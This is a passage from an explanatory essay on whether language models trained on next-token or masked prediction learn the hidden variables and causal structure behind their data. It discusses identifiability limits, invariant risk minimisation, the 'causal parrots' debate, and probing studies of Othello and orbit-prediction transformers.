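The second condition conflicts with Cheng and Cotterell's proven limit on recovering a speaker's meaning from words alone, at least for concepts that depend on the situation. Liu and colleagues defend the third condition by arguing that each token relates to only a few concepts. That seems reasonable on average, but a word such as "walked" gives a lot of information about tense.

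Even where the theorem holds, nobody knows the matrix A in advance, and many combinations of matrix and concepts produce the same encodings. Liu and colleagues therefore add an assumption that only a few concepts are active in any one context. They report that the resulting method generally did better than sparse autoencoders in tests on Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models and on a task covering 113 datasets. These results support the method as a way to find useful features, but they depend on the extra assumption as well as the theorem.

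The probabilities in the theorem are those of the corpus. In the earlier example of dropped glasses, writers were eight times as likely to mention the outcome if the glass survived. This divides the odds of breakage in the corpus by 8 and lowers the log-odds by about 2.1. If writers' choices depend only on the outcome, the shift is the same in every context. A probe could then still rank contexts correctly by how likely the glass was to break, but its probabilities would be wrong.

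### Misjudging how common whole regimes are

These theorems generally assume that training reaches the lowest possible loss. Real training only gets close, and *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* (Cai and Shi, 2026) shows that a model can get extremely close while being badly wrong about the corpus. In the paper's example, the corpus contains code and prose, and the model has learned both perfectly but has their proportions wrong.

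Suppose half of the documents are code, but the model behaves as if three quarters were. If it has to predict a whole document with no tokens visible, this error adds 0.144 nats to its average loss. Now suppose it sees enough tokens that a model with the right mix would be 99.9% sure whether the document is code. The wrong mix triples the odds of code, so the model gives code a probability of 99.97% when it should be 99.9%, and 0.3% when it should be 0.1%. The same error about the mix now adds only about 0.0007 nats on average.

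Cai and Shi call this "mode blindness". They prove that the excess risk from a wrong mix is roughly proportional to the remaining uncertainty about the regime given the visible tokens. When this uncertainty shrinks exponentially as more tokens become visible, so does the excess risk. In one calculation, each item had 1,023 binary variables, and each variable indicated the right regime about 90% of the time. The same error in the mix added 0.144 nats of excess risk with no variables visible and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷³ nats with 767 visible.

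Such a small increase in loss also gives training almost no gradient for correcting the error. In a simulation with 63 variables, 31 of them visible, a model initially estimated one regime's share at 40%, when the true share was 50%. After 100,000 steps of gradient descent, its estimate was 40.0006%. When 10% of the masks left only one variable visible, the model halved its error in 776 steps.

The result therefore depends on the mask schedule, the rule that decides which tokens to hide and how often. BERT-style training hides a fixed share of the tokens, which always leaves many visible in a long text. Some text diffusion models instead draw the share at random between 0 and 100%. With 1,023 tokens, this hides all of them in about one of every 1,024 examples. Even hiding everything this rarely can be enough. For the wrong mix above, Cai and Shi calculated how many examples it takes for the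 average excess loss to equal its standard error. Hiding everything in one example per thousand reduced the number from about 6 × 10¹¹⁵ to about 16,000.

The remedy is therefore to include some masks that leave the regime uncertain. Hiding everything gives the strongest guarantee. If a share π of the masks do this and the excess risk is at most ε, then no probability that the model assigns to any set of texts is off by more than

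√(ε / 2π)

With π = 1% and ε = 0.0001 nats, that is about 7 percentage points. Cai and Shi prove that a schedule without full masks cannot offer a comparable guarantee for every corpus. Their proof uses a corpus of two texts that differ at every position. Any visible token identifies the text, so only fully masked examples test the model's estimate of how common each text is.

This guarantee holds only if the model assigns a joint probability to all the hidden tokens. If the model predicts each hidden token separately, masking every token tests only its estimate of how common each token is at each position. In the code-and-prose example, that would usually still reveal the mix of code and prose, because the two use different tokens, but it would not show that the model has learned the right combinations of tokens.

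Real text may also be less extreme than the simulations. Cai and Shi trained simple classifiers to distinguish Python code from English web pages. The estimated uncertainty fell about 183-fold as the visible text grew from 1 to 1,024 tokens. Over most of the range they could measure reliably, it fell roughly in inverse proportion to length, not exponentially. They call these measurements exploratory because better classifiers might give lower estimates.

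Next-token prediction is less exposed to this problem because the model must predict the start of each document with little or no context. The penalty for misjudging the mix adds up to the full 0.144 nats over a whole document. But over 1,000 tokens this averages only 0.00014 nats per token, so the error would barely change the model's reported loss.

A model that learns the right mix of code and other text has only matched its corpus, where code may be more common than in the writing the corpus is meant to represent. This excess of code barely affects predictions once the context shows whether the text is code, so it matters mainly for short or ambiguous prompts.

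### Variables without arrows

Suppose a model learns from sound recordings of Rex and Fido and perfectly recovers two variables, one for each dog's barking. It has reconstructed the neighbour's log, which fits at least three causal explanations. The causal hierarchy theorem applies whether a model recovered the variables or a person recorded them.

If a theorem identifies variables only up to a rotation, it doesn't even determine which variables the causal arrows should connect. Suppose the lamp's height now affects its brightness, with a correlation of 0.6 between them, and that each still has variance 1. The mixed variables u and v have variances of 1.6 and 0.4 and a correlation of zero. Someone examining a model that encodes u and v would see two unrelated variables, although one of the true variables causes the other.

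Some theorems assume some of the causal directions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that content can affect style but not the reverse. They also chose the causal relations in their Causal3DIdent dataset, where the hares tend to match the colours of the background and the spotlight, like camouflaged animals. An encoder that recovered all three colours would capture this correlation, but the images don't show whether the hare's colour depends on the background's or the reverse.

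Augmentation supplies some causal information. Von Kügelgen and colleagues interpret an augmented image as a counterfactual, showing what the picture would have looked like if only its style had been different. This depends on the developer knowing which changes leave the content alone. Because augmentation never changes the content, it provides no evidence about how one content variable affects another.

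## How varied data and recorded interventions reveal causes

The neighbour's log of barking dogs leaves three explanations open because the neighbour only watched. Suppose that, on evenings picked by a coin toss, the neighbour now makes Rex bark with a whistle only Rex can hear, and notes this in the log. Fido barks on 80% of those evenings if Rex sets him off, and on 50% if Fido sets off Rex or a fox sets off both. A second whistle, for Fido, would distinguish the last two explanations. Anyone who reads the new log learns as much from it as the neighbour did.

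The main reply to Pearl's argument that a system trained to predict observed data stays at the level of association is that the data can include records of interventions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the experimental results in a scientific paper are still interventional data for someone who only reads the paper. Web text describes experiments, debugging sessions and everyday actions, often with an explanation of the outcome. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, give the example of Alice in Wonderland, who eats a cake to find out whether it will make her grow or shrink.

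Training rewards a model for using such records. If the fox explanation is true, a model that ignores the whistle and always gives Fido an 80% chance of joining in has an average loss of 0.916 nats on the whistle evenings, compared with 0.693 nats for a model that has learned what the whistle changes.

### When a recorded action works as an experiment

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) shows that ordinary conditional probabilities equal the interventional ones if a model sees the action and the full state of the system, and nothing unobserved drives both the action and the outcome. The log of actions must also cover the relevant actions and states. An ordinary predictor can then learn the effects of actions without any special causal machinery.

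Text often breaks these conditions. Suppose that a fox really does set off both dogs, so that making Rex bark has no effect on Fido:

- The log may not mention the whistle. If the neighbour uses it on half of all evenings, Fido barks on 60% of the evenings when Rex does. That figure is wrong both for evenings when Rex barks by himself (80%) and for evenings when the neighbour makes him (50%).
- The neighbour may have a reason for acting that also affects the outcome. If the neighbour blows the whistle only when the fox is there, Fido barks on 89% of whistle evenings, and Rex seems to have a strong effect.
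- The neighbour may write down mainly the successes. If every whistle evening on which Fido barked gets into the log but only a quarter of the others do, Fido barks in 80% of the entries. That is exactly what a reader would expect if Rex set him off.

The last case is another example of selection bias, so a model can learn false things about interventions from a corpus of experiments, as it can about people from a corpus of biographies.

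### 59,049 small causal models

Butkus and Kriegeskorte tested whether next-token prediction on recorded interventions can produce a usable causal model. They invented a simple language for describing systems of four variables, V1 to V4. Each variable is the sum of a constant, some random noise and the weighted values of the variables before it. The six weights and four constants can each be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible systems.

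The training text had two kinds of string, both starting with a four-letter code that named the system. Data strings gave the values of the variables after zero, one or two interventions. Inference strings gave the solution to a counterfactual problem, namely what the variables would have been under a certain intervention, given some observed values. For example, suppose V2 equals V1 plus noise, and the observed values are 2.0 for V1 and 2.3 for V2. The noise must have been 0.3, so if V1 had been set to −1.0, V2 would have been −0.7.

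For 1,000 of the systems, the researchers left out all the inference strings. The trained transformer's estimates of the counterfactual averages for these systems were off by 0.016 on average, compared with 2.237 for a baseline that always predicted the overall average. Its error on systems with both kinds of string was almost the same, at 0.017. A network that had merely memorised answers would have failed on the 1,000 systems, so the transformer had evidently learned a general method from the solved problems and could apply it to systems for which it had seen only experimental data.

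Butkus and Kriegeskorte then looked for the causal models inside the network by training linear decoders to read each weight and constant from its activity just after the system's code. Guessing would be right a third of the time. In the seventh of 12 layers, the decoders were right about V1's constant in all cases, V1's effect on V2 in 76% and V4's constant in 50%. The network's answers are almost perfect, so it must either store some of this information in a form that a linear decoder misses or compute it later in the string.

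To test whether the network uses the information the decoders read, the researchers edited its activity until the decoder's output indicated that V1 affected V2, which is false in the true system. The network's answers to a counterfactual query then changed to match the altered system. This is good evidence that the activity affects the answer. But it is only one example, and they edited the third layer, where the decoder for that weight was right only 40% of the time.

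Several features made the task much easier than learning causes from a web corpus:

- Special tokens marked every intervention and every observation.
- The variables had a fixed causal order, so V3 could never affect V1.
- The noise terms were independent, so there were no hidden confounders.
- The researchers generated data for every system by the same rule, with no selection of results.
- Each string named its system, so the network never had to work out which system a text was about.

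The experiment refutes the claim that a network trained to predict tokens can't learn to answer causal questions. It doesn't show that the network needed the interventions, because with a fixed order and independent noise, observations alone would in principle determine all the weights. For the same reason, the result doesn't conflict with the causal hierarchy theorem. Llama 2 did far worse when Joshi and colleagues trained it on counterfactual texts about fictional events, perhaps because those texts included no solved problems showing how to infer causes from such evidence.

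### Learning how to experiment

A model can also learn a method for finding causes, then use it to find them once it can act. Lampinen and colleagues start by imagining an expert who faces many different systems. In each one, the expert first sets every variable in turn to see what happens, then uses the results to reach a goal. They argue that a learner that imitates the expert will run the same experiments on a new system and so get the information it needs, even though its training data didn't include that system.

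They tested this with systems of five variables, A to E. The agent learned only by imitating records of an expert, and in those records D never affected E, directly or indirectly. The researchers then let the agent act in systems where E depended mainly on D and asked it to make E as large as possible. It earned close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert strategy better than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations. In a version with ten variables, the agent also learned to experiment on only the five relevant ones, including in combinations the records had never covered.

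The agent had to intervene during the test because watching the system was not enough. This fits the theory, since the agent learned the facts about each new system from its own experiments. Lampinen and colleagues caution that their systems were small and had no feedback loops, and that learning by acting is often more effective.

Explanations helped in a harder task, where the agent saw pixels and had to find out whether colour, shape or texture earned a reward. In one version, the rewarded object in the training data was always unusual in all three respects, so agents could not tell from the data which one mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose objects by shape, and explanations mentioning another feature led agents to choose by that feature. By the same logic, false explanations would have influenced the agents' choices just as strongly,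 so this remedy depends on the quality of the explanations in a corpus.

The researchers gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the answer was always one of two features, such as colour or shape. Chinchilla could then experiment and choose correctly when the answer was a third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

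### Inferring a hidden common cause

In these experiments, the records name every relevant variable, but writers often mention effects and leave out the cause, so a model must infer it. Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, studied this with 45 transformers of about 4,000 parameters each. The training text came from three contexts, each with its own six symbols. In every context, a yes-or-no cause had two yes-or-no effects, like the fox and the two dogs, and the text listed all three values in random order.

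Suppose each effect matches the cause 80% of the time. Seeing one effect makes the matching value of the cause 80% likely, and seeing two that agree makes it 94% likely. In one context, the researchers gave the networks no chance to learn to predict the cause from both effects. The networks still moved towards the right answer, though they underestimated the combined evidence. They had apparently carried over a way of combining evidence from the other two contexts.

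Mohammadpour and Franke found a direction in the networks' activity that tracked the likely value of the cause. When they pushed the activity along this direction, the predictions for the cause and the unseen effect changed together, by about the amounts Bayes' rule requires. The networks had therefore learned a variable that works like the common cause in prediction. But, as with the rain and umbrellas, a chain of causes would produce the same probabilities, and they acknowledge that they could not determine the variable's exact causal role with their set-up.

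### What a second source adds

Differences between data sources can help reveal causes even when nobody records an intervention. On the first street, each dog barks on 80% of the evenings when the other does. Suppose a second street has a similar pair of dogs, also called Rex and Fido, but whatever starts the barking there, either one of the dogs or the fox, is active on 80% of evenings instead of 50%.

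| Explanation | Chance in the second street that Fido barks when Rex does | Chance that Rex barks when Fido does |
|---|---|---|
| Rex sets off Fido | 80% | 94% |
| Fido sets off Rex | 94% | 80% |
| A fox sets off both | 86% | 86% |

The three explanations now predict different logs. If Rex sets off Fido, Fido's response to Rex is a mechanism, and it stays the same when Rex barks more often. The probability that Rex barked, given that Fido did, isn't a mechanism, so it changes. This reasoning assumes that only one thing differs between the streets. If Fido's response could also differ, all three explanations could fit the logs again.

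*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) describes invariant causal prediction, a 2016 method that builds on this idea. The method treats each source, or environment, as the result of interventions that do not change the mechanism behind the target variable, then looks for variables whose relation to the target is the same in every source.

The same idea can separate a causal feature from a shortcut. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine photographs of cows from two countries, with 80% of the cows in pastures in one and 90% in the other. To complete the example, suppose that half of the animals are cows and half are camels, that camels appear in deserts at the same rates, and that, as in the earlier blurry photographs, the animal's shape is right only 75% of the time:

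| How often each clue indicates the right animal | First country | Second country | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Background | 80% | 90% | 85% |

Looking at each country separately shows that the background's reliability varies between countries while the shape's stays the same. A model's loss on the pooled photographs does not measure this difference. Using the background as well as the shape lowers that loss from 0.562 to 0.354 nats, assuming the two clues' errors are independent. The model will therefore follow the background even in a third country where the background is misleading, like the ideal predictor in the earlier example.

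In this example, pooling removes the incentive to use the background only if the background's average reliability is exactly 50%. If half the photographs come from a source where the background predicts correctly 90% of the time and half from one where it does so 10% of the time, the average is 50%. If the first source supplies three times as many photographs as the second, the average is 70% and the background is useful.

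Even if the background's correlations with the label in two sources cancel exactly, a model can still use the background when the input reveals which source it came from. The model will learn to predict one label from a given background in the first source and the opposite label in the second, because this lowers its loss. Web text contains many clues to its source, including spelling, layout and subject matter. A language model trained on varied text can therefore learn a different shortcut for each source instead of learning to avoid shortcuts.

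### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues argue that shuffling data from different sources destroys the information that shows which correlations are stable. Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), keeps the sources separate. It looks for an encoding Φ and a classifier w that

minimise Σ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must also minimise Rₑ(w∘Φ) in each source e

Here Rₑ is the average loss in source e. In the photographs, an encoding that keeps only the shape passes, because the best prediction from it is "75% likely" in both countries. An encoding that keeps the background fails, because the best prediction from it is 80% in one country and 90% in the other. An encoding that keeps nothing also passes, so the method must minimise the loss as well.

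The exact problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a practical version, IRMv1, that replaces the requirement on w with a penalty. Later work has found serious weaknesses in both. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that with linear models, the method needs more sources than there are varying features, or it will rely on some of those features. If 100 aspects of the background vary, it needs at least 101 sources. With nonlinear models, they construct a predictor that almost satisfies the method's objective and looks right on the training sources, but behaves like an ordinary pooled predictor on sources that are different enough, so its accuracy is close to zero if the cue reverses there.

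*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that IRMv1, the practical version of the method, can miss the right features even on simple problems like those that motivated it, and can then do worse on new sources than ordinary training. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) also finds that IRMv1 overfits to a limited set of sources. *DivIL* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which these methods can discard invariant features because the training sources make them look unstable.

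Better optimisation would not fix a poor choice of sources. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a spurious feature can look invariant if the sources do not vary it. If 90% of cows stood in pastures in both countries, the background would pass the test along with the shape. Selection can also make a good feature fail the test. If one country's photographers photographed nine cows for every camel, an animal that looked like a cow would be a cow 96% of the time there instead of 75%, although cows looked the same in both countries.

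Passing the test doesn't establish the direction of causation either. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that in their model, the label could cause the invariant features or the features could cause the label. For example, a cow's shape appears in a photograph because a cow was there.

### Whether ordinary training favours stable features

Large language models train without any such constraint, so it matters whether ordinary training can have a similar effect. *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance* (Xu, Gu and Fang, 2024) proves that it can in a simple model where the target depends on one signal that is the same in every source and a spurious one that varies. A model trained on batches that mix the sources learns the stable signal plus the spurious signal's average across sources. But if each batch comes from a single source and the training steps are large, the model learns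 something close to the stable signal alone.

A simplified example shows why. While the model's weight on the spurious signal is small, each training step multiplies it by a factor that depends on the data source. Suppose the factor is 1.5 for one source and 0.6 for the other. Taking one step on each source multiplies the weight by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so it shrinks. If each batch mixes the two sources, every step multiplies the weight by the average factor, 1.05, so it grows.

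The effect requires the signal to vary widely relative to its average. In this simplified version, the signal must also reverse in some source. The background signal doesn't reverse in either country, so data from both would increase its weight. Developers of language models also usually shuffle their text so that each batch contains a representative mix, and the theorem predicts that the spurious signal survives under those conditions. The result is therefore weak evidence that standard pretraining favours causes.

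Varied training data can also improve counterfactual prediction. In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) trained transformers on sequences of examples in which Y was a multiple of X plus noise, with a different multiple in each sequence. The network had to infer the multiple and the noise, then predict what Y would have been for another X. For example, if the multiple is 2 and X = 3 went with Y = 7, then X = 5 would have given Y = 11. More varied training sequences led to smaller errors, including on test sequences from a different distribution. But X caused Y in every sequence, so the networks only had to learn the size of the effect, not its direction. Miller and colleagues also cite a proof that causal structure that can't be identified from uniform observational data can be identified from data spanning several domains.

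### Words as difference makers

The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch thinks variety is the key to how language models work. His *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) argues that training implements the method of difference, which scientists have used for centuries. For example, to find out which switch controls a ceiling light, someone can flip one switch and leave the others alone. If the light changes, that switch is relevant.

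In a language model, the earlier tokens are the switches and the next token is the light. In the sentence "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'", changing either "dog" or "German" would change the last word, so both are relevant. Training starts with small random weights, so the model at first gives all tokens about equal weight. It then learns which tokens matter from texts that are alike in some respects and different in others. Pietsch points out that developers look for varied text and remove duplicates, which suggests that variation matters more than repetition.

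The method of difference requires what Pietsch calls homogeneity, meaning that the cases must agree in every relevant circumstance except the one under examination. Suppose two diary entries are identical except that the first says umbrellas were up and the street was wet, while the second says umbrellas were down and the street was dry. The word "up" makes a real difference to the next word, but the umbrellas didn't make the street wet. It was wet because it rained on the first day, which neither entry mentions. Homogeneity plays the same role here as the assumption that there are no hidden confounders.

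Pietsch holds that the structure a model finds in text represents relationships in the world if the training corpora are adequately chosen. This is plausible for relationships between words, since the text contains nearly everything relevant to them. For relationships between events, the main difficulty is choosing adequate corpora. A corpus that reports experiments can be adequate because the experimenters held other factors constant. Gradient descent lowers the loss whether or not the corpus is adequate.

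### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) offer a simpler explanation for the causal knowledge of language models. A person can learn that temperature falls with altitude by collecting measurements and inferring the relationship, or by reading about it in an encyclopedia. They argue that language models learn only in the second way, and so "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data".

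Zečević and colleagues make this precise with a meta structural causal model, whose variables are facts about another causal model. Observing it therefore answers questions about interventions in the other model. For example, countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per person, probably because they are richer. Data on chocolate and prizes can't establish that eating more chocolate would not win a country more prizes, but a corpus in which people write that wealth explains both can, because it contains the missing causal assumption. Zečević and colleagues therefore accept that text can get around the causal hierarchy theorem. They conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only if the relevant fact was in its training data and reciting it was the best way to lower the loss.

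They acknowledge that proving this would require tracing the facts in the training data, which is hardly feasible, so they tested the models' answers instead. GPT-3 got 45% of 20 questions about causal chains right, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. The causal graphs it described also changed with the wording of the question. GPT-4 got all 20 right, although an earlier version of the questions may have been in its training data. It also answered all six questions about invented things called Quab, Blaong and Wahrg. The training data is unlikely to include what a Quab causes, so GPT-4 must have applied a general rule to the causal links stated in the questions, rather than only reciting facts.

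Lampinen and colleagues reply that we should not assume language models can only repeat causal structures they have read about. They cite Chinchilla's success with a feature that was never the answer in its examples. Zečević and colleagues fairly object to this kind of evidence because, when a prompt includes worked reasoning, it is hard to tell whether a model understands the task or is copying the procedure.

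*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) takes a middle position, holding that a language model has learned how scientists write about causes, and that these patterns reflect real causes because the scientists understood those causes. On this view, a model's second-hand causal knowledge can be useful, but it is only as good as the scientists' knowledge.

### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

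Pietsch and Zečević et al. both expect a model to answer correctly when its training text states the answer often enough, so testing one account against the other requires control over that text. Researchers could invent substances and write reports of experiments on them without stating any conclusions. The experiments would vary one condition at a time for half of the substances and several at once for the other half. For a separate set of substances, the text would state the conclusions but describe no experiments. If Pietsch is right, the model should learn the effects of conditions that were varied one at a time and do worse on those varied together, whereas if Zečević et al. are right, it should know only the effects that the text states.

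The 1,000 systems without inference strings in Butkus and Kriegeskorte's experiment come close to such a test. The network gave correct counterfactual answers that no training string contained, which counts against a literal version of the parrot account. However, the data strings did report the results of interventions, and Zečević and colleagues state their conjecture for interventions, though they expect it to extend to counterfactuals. The network was also trained on solved problems for 58,049 other systems, which is far more help than ordinary text offers.

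A good test would also use cases where the correlation and the causal effect have opposite signs, so that a model relying on the correlation gets the direction of the effect wrong. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) does this with 50 artificial worlds in which X raises Y but a confounder makes the two negatively correlated.

Editing a model's internal activity could provide further evidence. If the model has stored causal facts as separate sentences, changing one should not affect the others. If it computes its answers from a causal model, removing the link from rain to wet streets should also change its answers about slippery pavements, wet shoes and what would have happened on a dry day.

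## What tests of trained models show

Researchers can check directly whether a trained network has learned the variables behind its data if they know what those variables are. They use three kinds of test, which can give different results for the same network. Suppose a model has learned to predict the neighbour's log, and a fox that is never recorded in the log makes both dogs bark.

- **Decoding:** Train a small separate model, called a probe, to tell from the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) whether the fox was there. If the probe succeeds on new evenings, the activations contain that information. The network may still make no use of it, and a powerful probe may have worked out the answer itself from traces of the barking.
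- **Editing:** Change the activations until the probe reports a fox, then see whether the predictions for both dogs change as they should. If they do, this part of the network's activity affects its output on this task.
- **Extrapolation:** Train the network a little further on a new task that depends only on the fox, such as predicting whether any hens are missing. If it generalises correctly from a few evenings, the fox is a variable it readily learns with. If it doesn't, it may still contain the information, because the extra training may have built on other features.

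### Othello without a board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any opposing discs that they trap between their own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on lists of the squares players chose, without giving it the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction in new games was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A version trained without any games that start with one particular opening move still had an error rate of 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

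Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. In the best layer, nonlinear probes misclassified 1.7% of squares. On an untrained network, which preserves some information about the moves by accident, they misclassified 26%. Linear probes misclassified more than 20% of squares even on the trained network.

The linear probes failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network encodes discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. Black discs are "mine" on one turn and "yours" on the next, so no fixed weighted sum can convert these labels into colours. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached high accuracy by the fourth layer. In *Linear Latent World Models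 in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) report that such probes work even on a single-layer network.

To test whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues edited its activations so that the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions had an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the edit had not changed them. The method worked equally well on positions that no legal game can reach (0.06 errors versus 2.59), so the network wasn't just recalling boards from similar games. They had to repeat the edit in several layers, because later layers partly restored the original board from the list of moves.

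Later studies generally support these findings. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeats the test with seven kinds of language model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and reports more direct evidence that they learn the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises earlier work as showing that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find the legal moves.

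This is good evidence that predicting tokens can produce a representation of the hidden state behind them. But Othello is close to a best case. The moves determine the board, the records leave nothing out, and the random games have no preference for good moves. Li and colleagues also trained a version on about 110,000 games by expert players. It predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the best probes misclassified about 9.4% of squares. Its predictions often depended on squares that don't affect whether a move is legal, presumably because experts choose moves for strategic reasons. There were also far fewer expert games than random ones, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the experts' selection of moves.

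### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, introduced an extrapolation test that they call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others when the data are compatible with several. The test has three steps:

1. Choose the variables that the network should have learned, which together form the "state".
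2. Create many small datasets whose labels depend only on the state, and train a separate copy of the network on each.
3. Check whether the copies treat new inputs alike when their states are alike, and differently when their states differ.

The labels can follow any rule, so the test does not depend on the network finding one correct answer. It also avoids the problem with the first Othello probes, because it doesn't matter whether the network encodes discs as black and white or as the current player's and the opponent's.

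In the main experiment, researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions for new systems were very accurate. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had assumed that each planet would stay where it was.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues trained 100 copies of the network on simple functions of this state. The copies often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states, and different answers for orbits with very similar states.

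They also trained the network further to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After seeing 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment, the researchers trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. A simple method that received the true state and averaged the two most similar known cases recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

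This last comparison isn't entirely fair. When a planet is much lighter than its sun, its mass barely affects its orbit, but the force on it is proportional to that mass, so even a perfect model of orbits couldn't calculate the force from the orbit alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the model two force values from each test system, so that it only had to work out the effect of distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the resulting formula was still wrong. The missing masses therefore probably don't explain the failure.

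Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the same fine-tuned network, so the changing formulas may only mean that its predictions don't follow any simple law.

The researchers also ran a small test of three language models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on five solar systems. The prompt gave positions in a solar system and ten force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining values were poor. All three models date from 2025 or earlier.

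### What the networks learned instead

Vafa and colleagues applied the same test to Othello and to a simpler game, in which a player on a line of five squares moves left, moves right or stays put. They trained five kinds of network to predict the next move. At least 99% of the networks' top predictions were legal in both games.

For the extrapolation test, the researchers gave each state a random label of 0 or 1 and trained copies of each network on 100 labelled sequences. The table shows results for the transformer and for an LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the network's answers carry no information about the state.

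| Network | Trained to predict moves first? | Line: same state, same answer | Line: different states, different answers | Othello: same state, same answer | Othello: different states, different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | No | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer | Yes | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM | No | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| LSTM | Yes | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

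Learning to predict moves helped the LSTM considerably on the line task but did not improve the transformer's scores on Othello. The LSTM may have benefited more because it has to carry the player's position forward in its hidden state, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier move and recompute the position when needed.

The networks also tended to confuse states that allow the same next moves. On the line, for example, a player on any of the three middle squares can move either way. In Othello, different boards can have the same legal moves, and the transformer scored 0.46 at telling such pairs apart, compared with 0.63 for other pairs. When the researchers trained a network to draw the board, it often got some discs wrong but still drew a board with the right legal moves. These results would be expected if training mainly rewards whatever helps predict the next token.

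But assigning labels at random makes for an unusual task. A network that represents the board but tends to give similar boards similar labels would score lower, even though that tendency is usually sensible. Pretraining on move prediction clearly helped on more natural tasks. For example, the transformer pretrained on moves correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

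The results of Li and Vafa are therefore compatible, because a network can encode the board and use it to choose legal moves, yet fail to rely on it when learning something new from 100 examples. How the network computes the board may also matter. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found an Othello network relied on many separate rules of thumb (a "bag of heuristics") instead of one coherent procedure.

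### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit network failed because of how Vafa and colleagues designed it. That network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so it had to learn from the data which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. A linear probe could explain 86% of the variation in a bin's true location, and points on a circular orbit turned into four blurry clouds. The network can't calculate a force that depends on distance if it doesn't represent distances accurately.

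In experiments with simple waves, doubling the number of bins required about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good map. When Liu and colleagues instead gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, small errors built up until predicted planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the positions during training largely fixed this.

The network still did not learn Newton's law until they also limited how far back it could look. If a planet's last two positions are r(t − Δt) and r(t), its next position is approximately

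r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms give the position the planet would reach if no force acted on it. The last term adds the effect of its acceleration a, which is proportional to the force. A network that sees only two positions therefore has to work out the acceleration, while one that sees 100 can fit an ellipse and follow the curve, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton. The probes found this difference:

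| Positions the network can see | Variation in force that a linear probe explains | Variation in the ellipse's shape that a linear probe explains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

The network that was given 100 positions predicted better, so a lower error did not mean a network had learned the force. The researchers had to rule out the alternative, and they knew how because they already knew Newton's law.

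Liu and colleagues did not edit the activations or repeat the inductive bias probe, so they showed only that the force is easy to decode. Their task was also easier, because every sun had the same gravitational pull. If the pull varied, as in Vafa and colleagues' data, two positions would not be enough to work out the acceleration. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network that has learned Newton's law would handle unfamiliar situations better, but they describe this as speculation.

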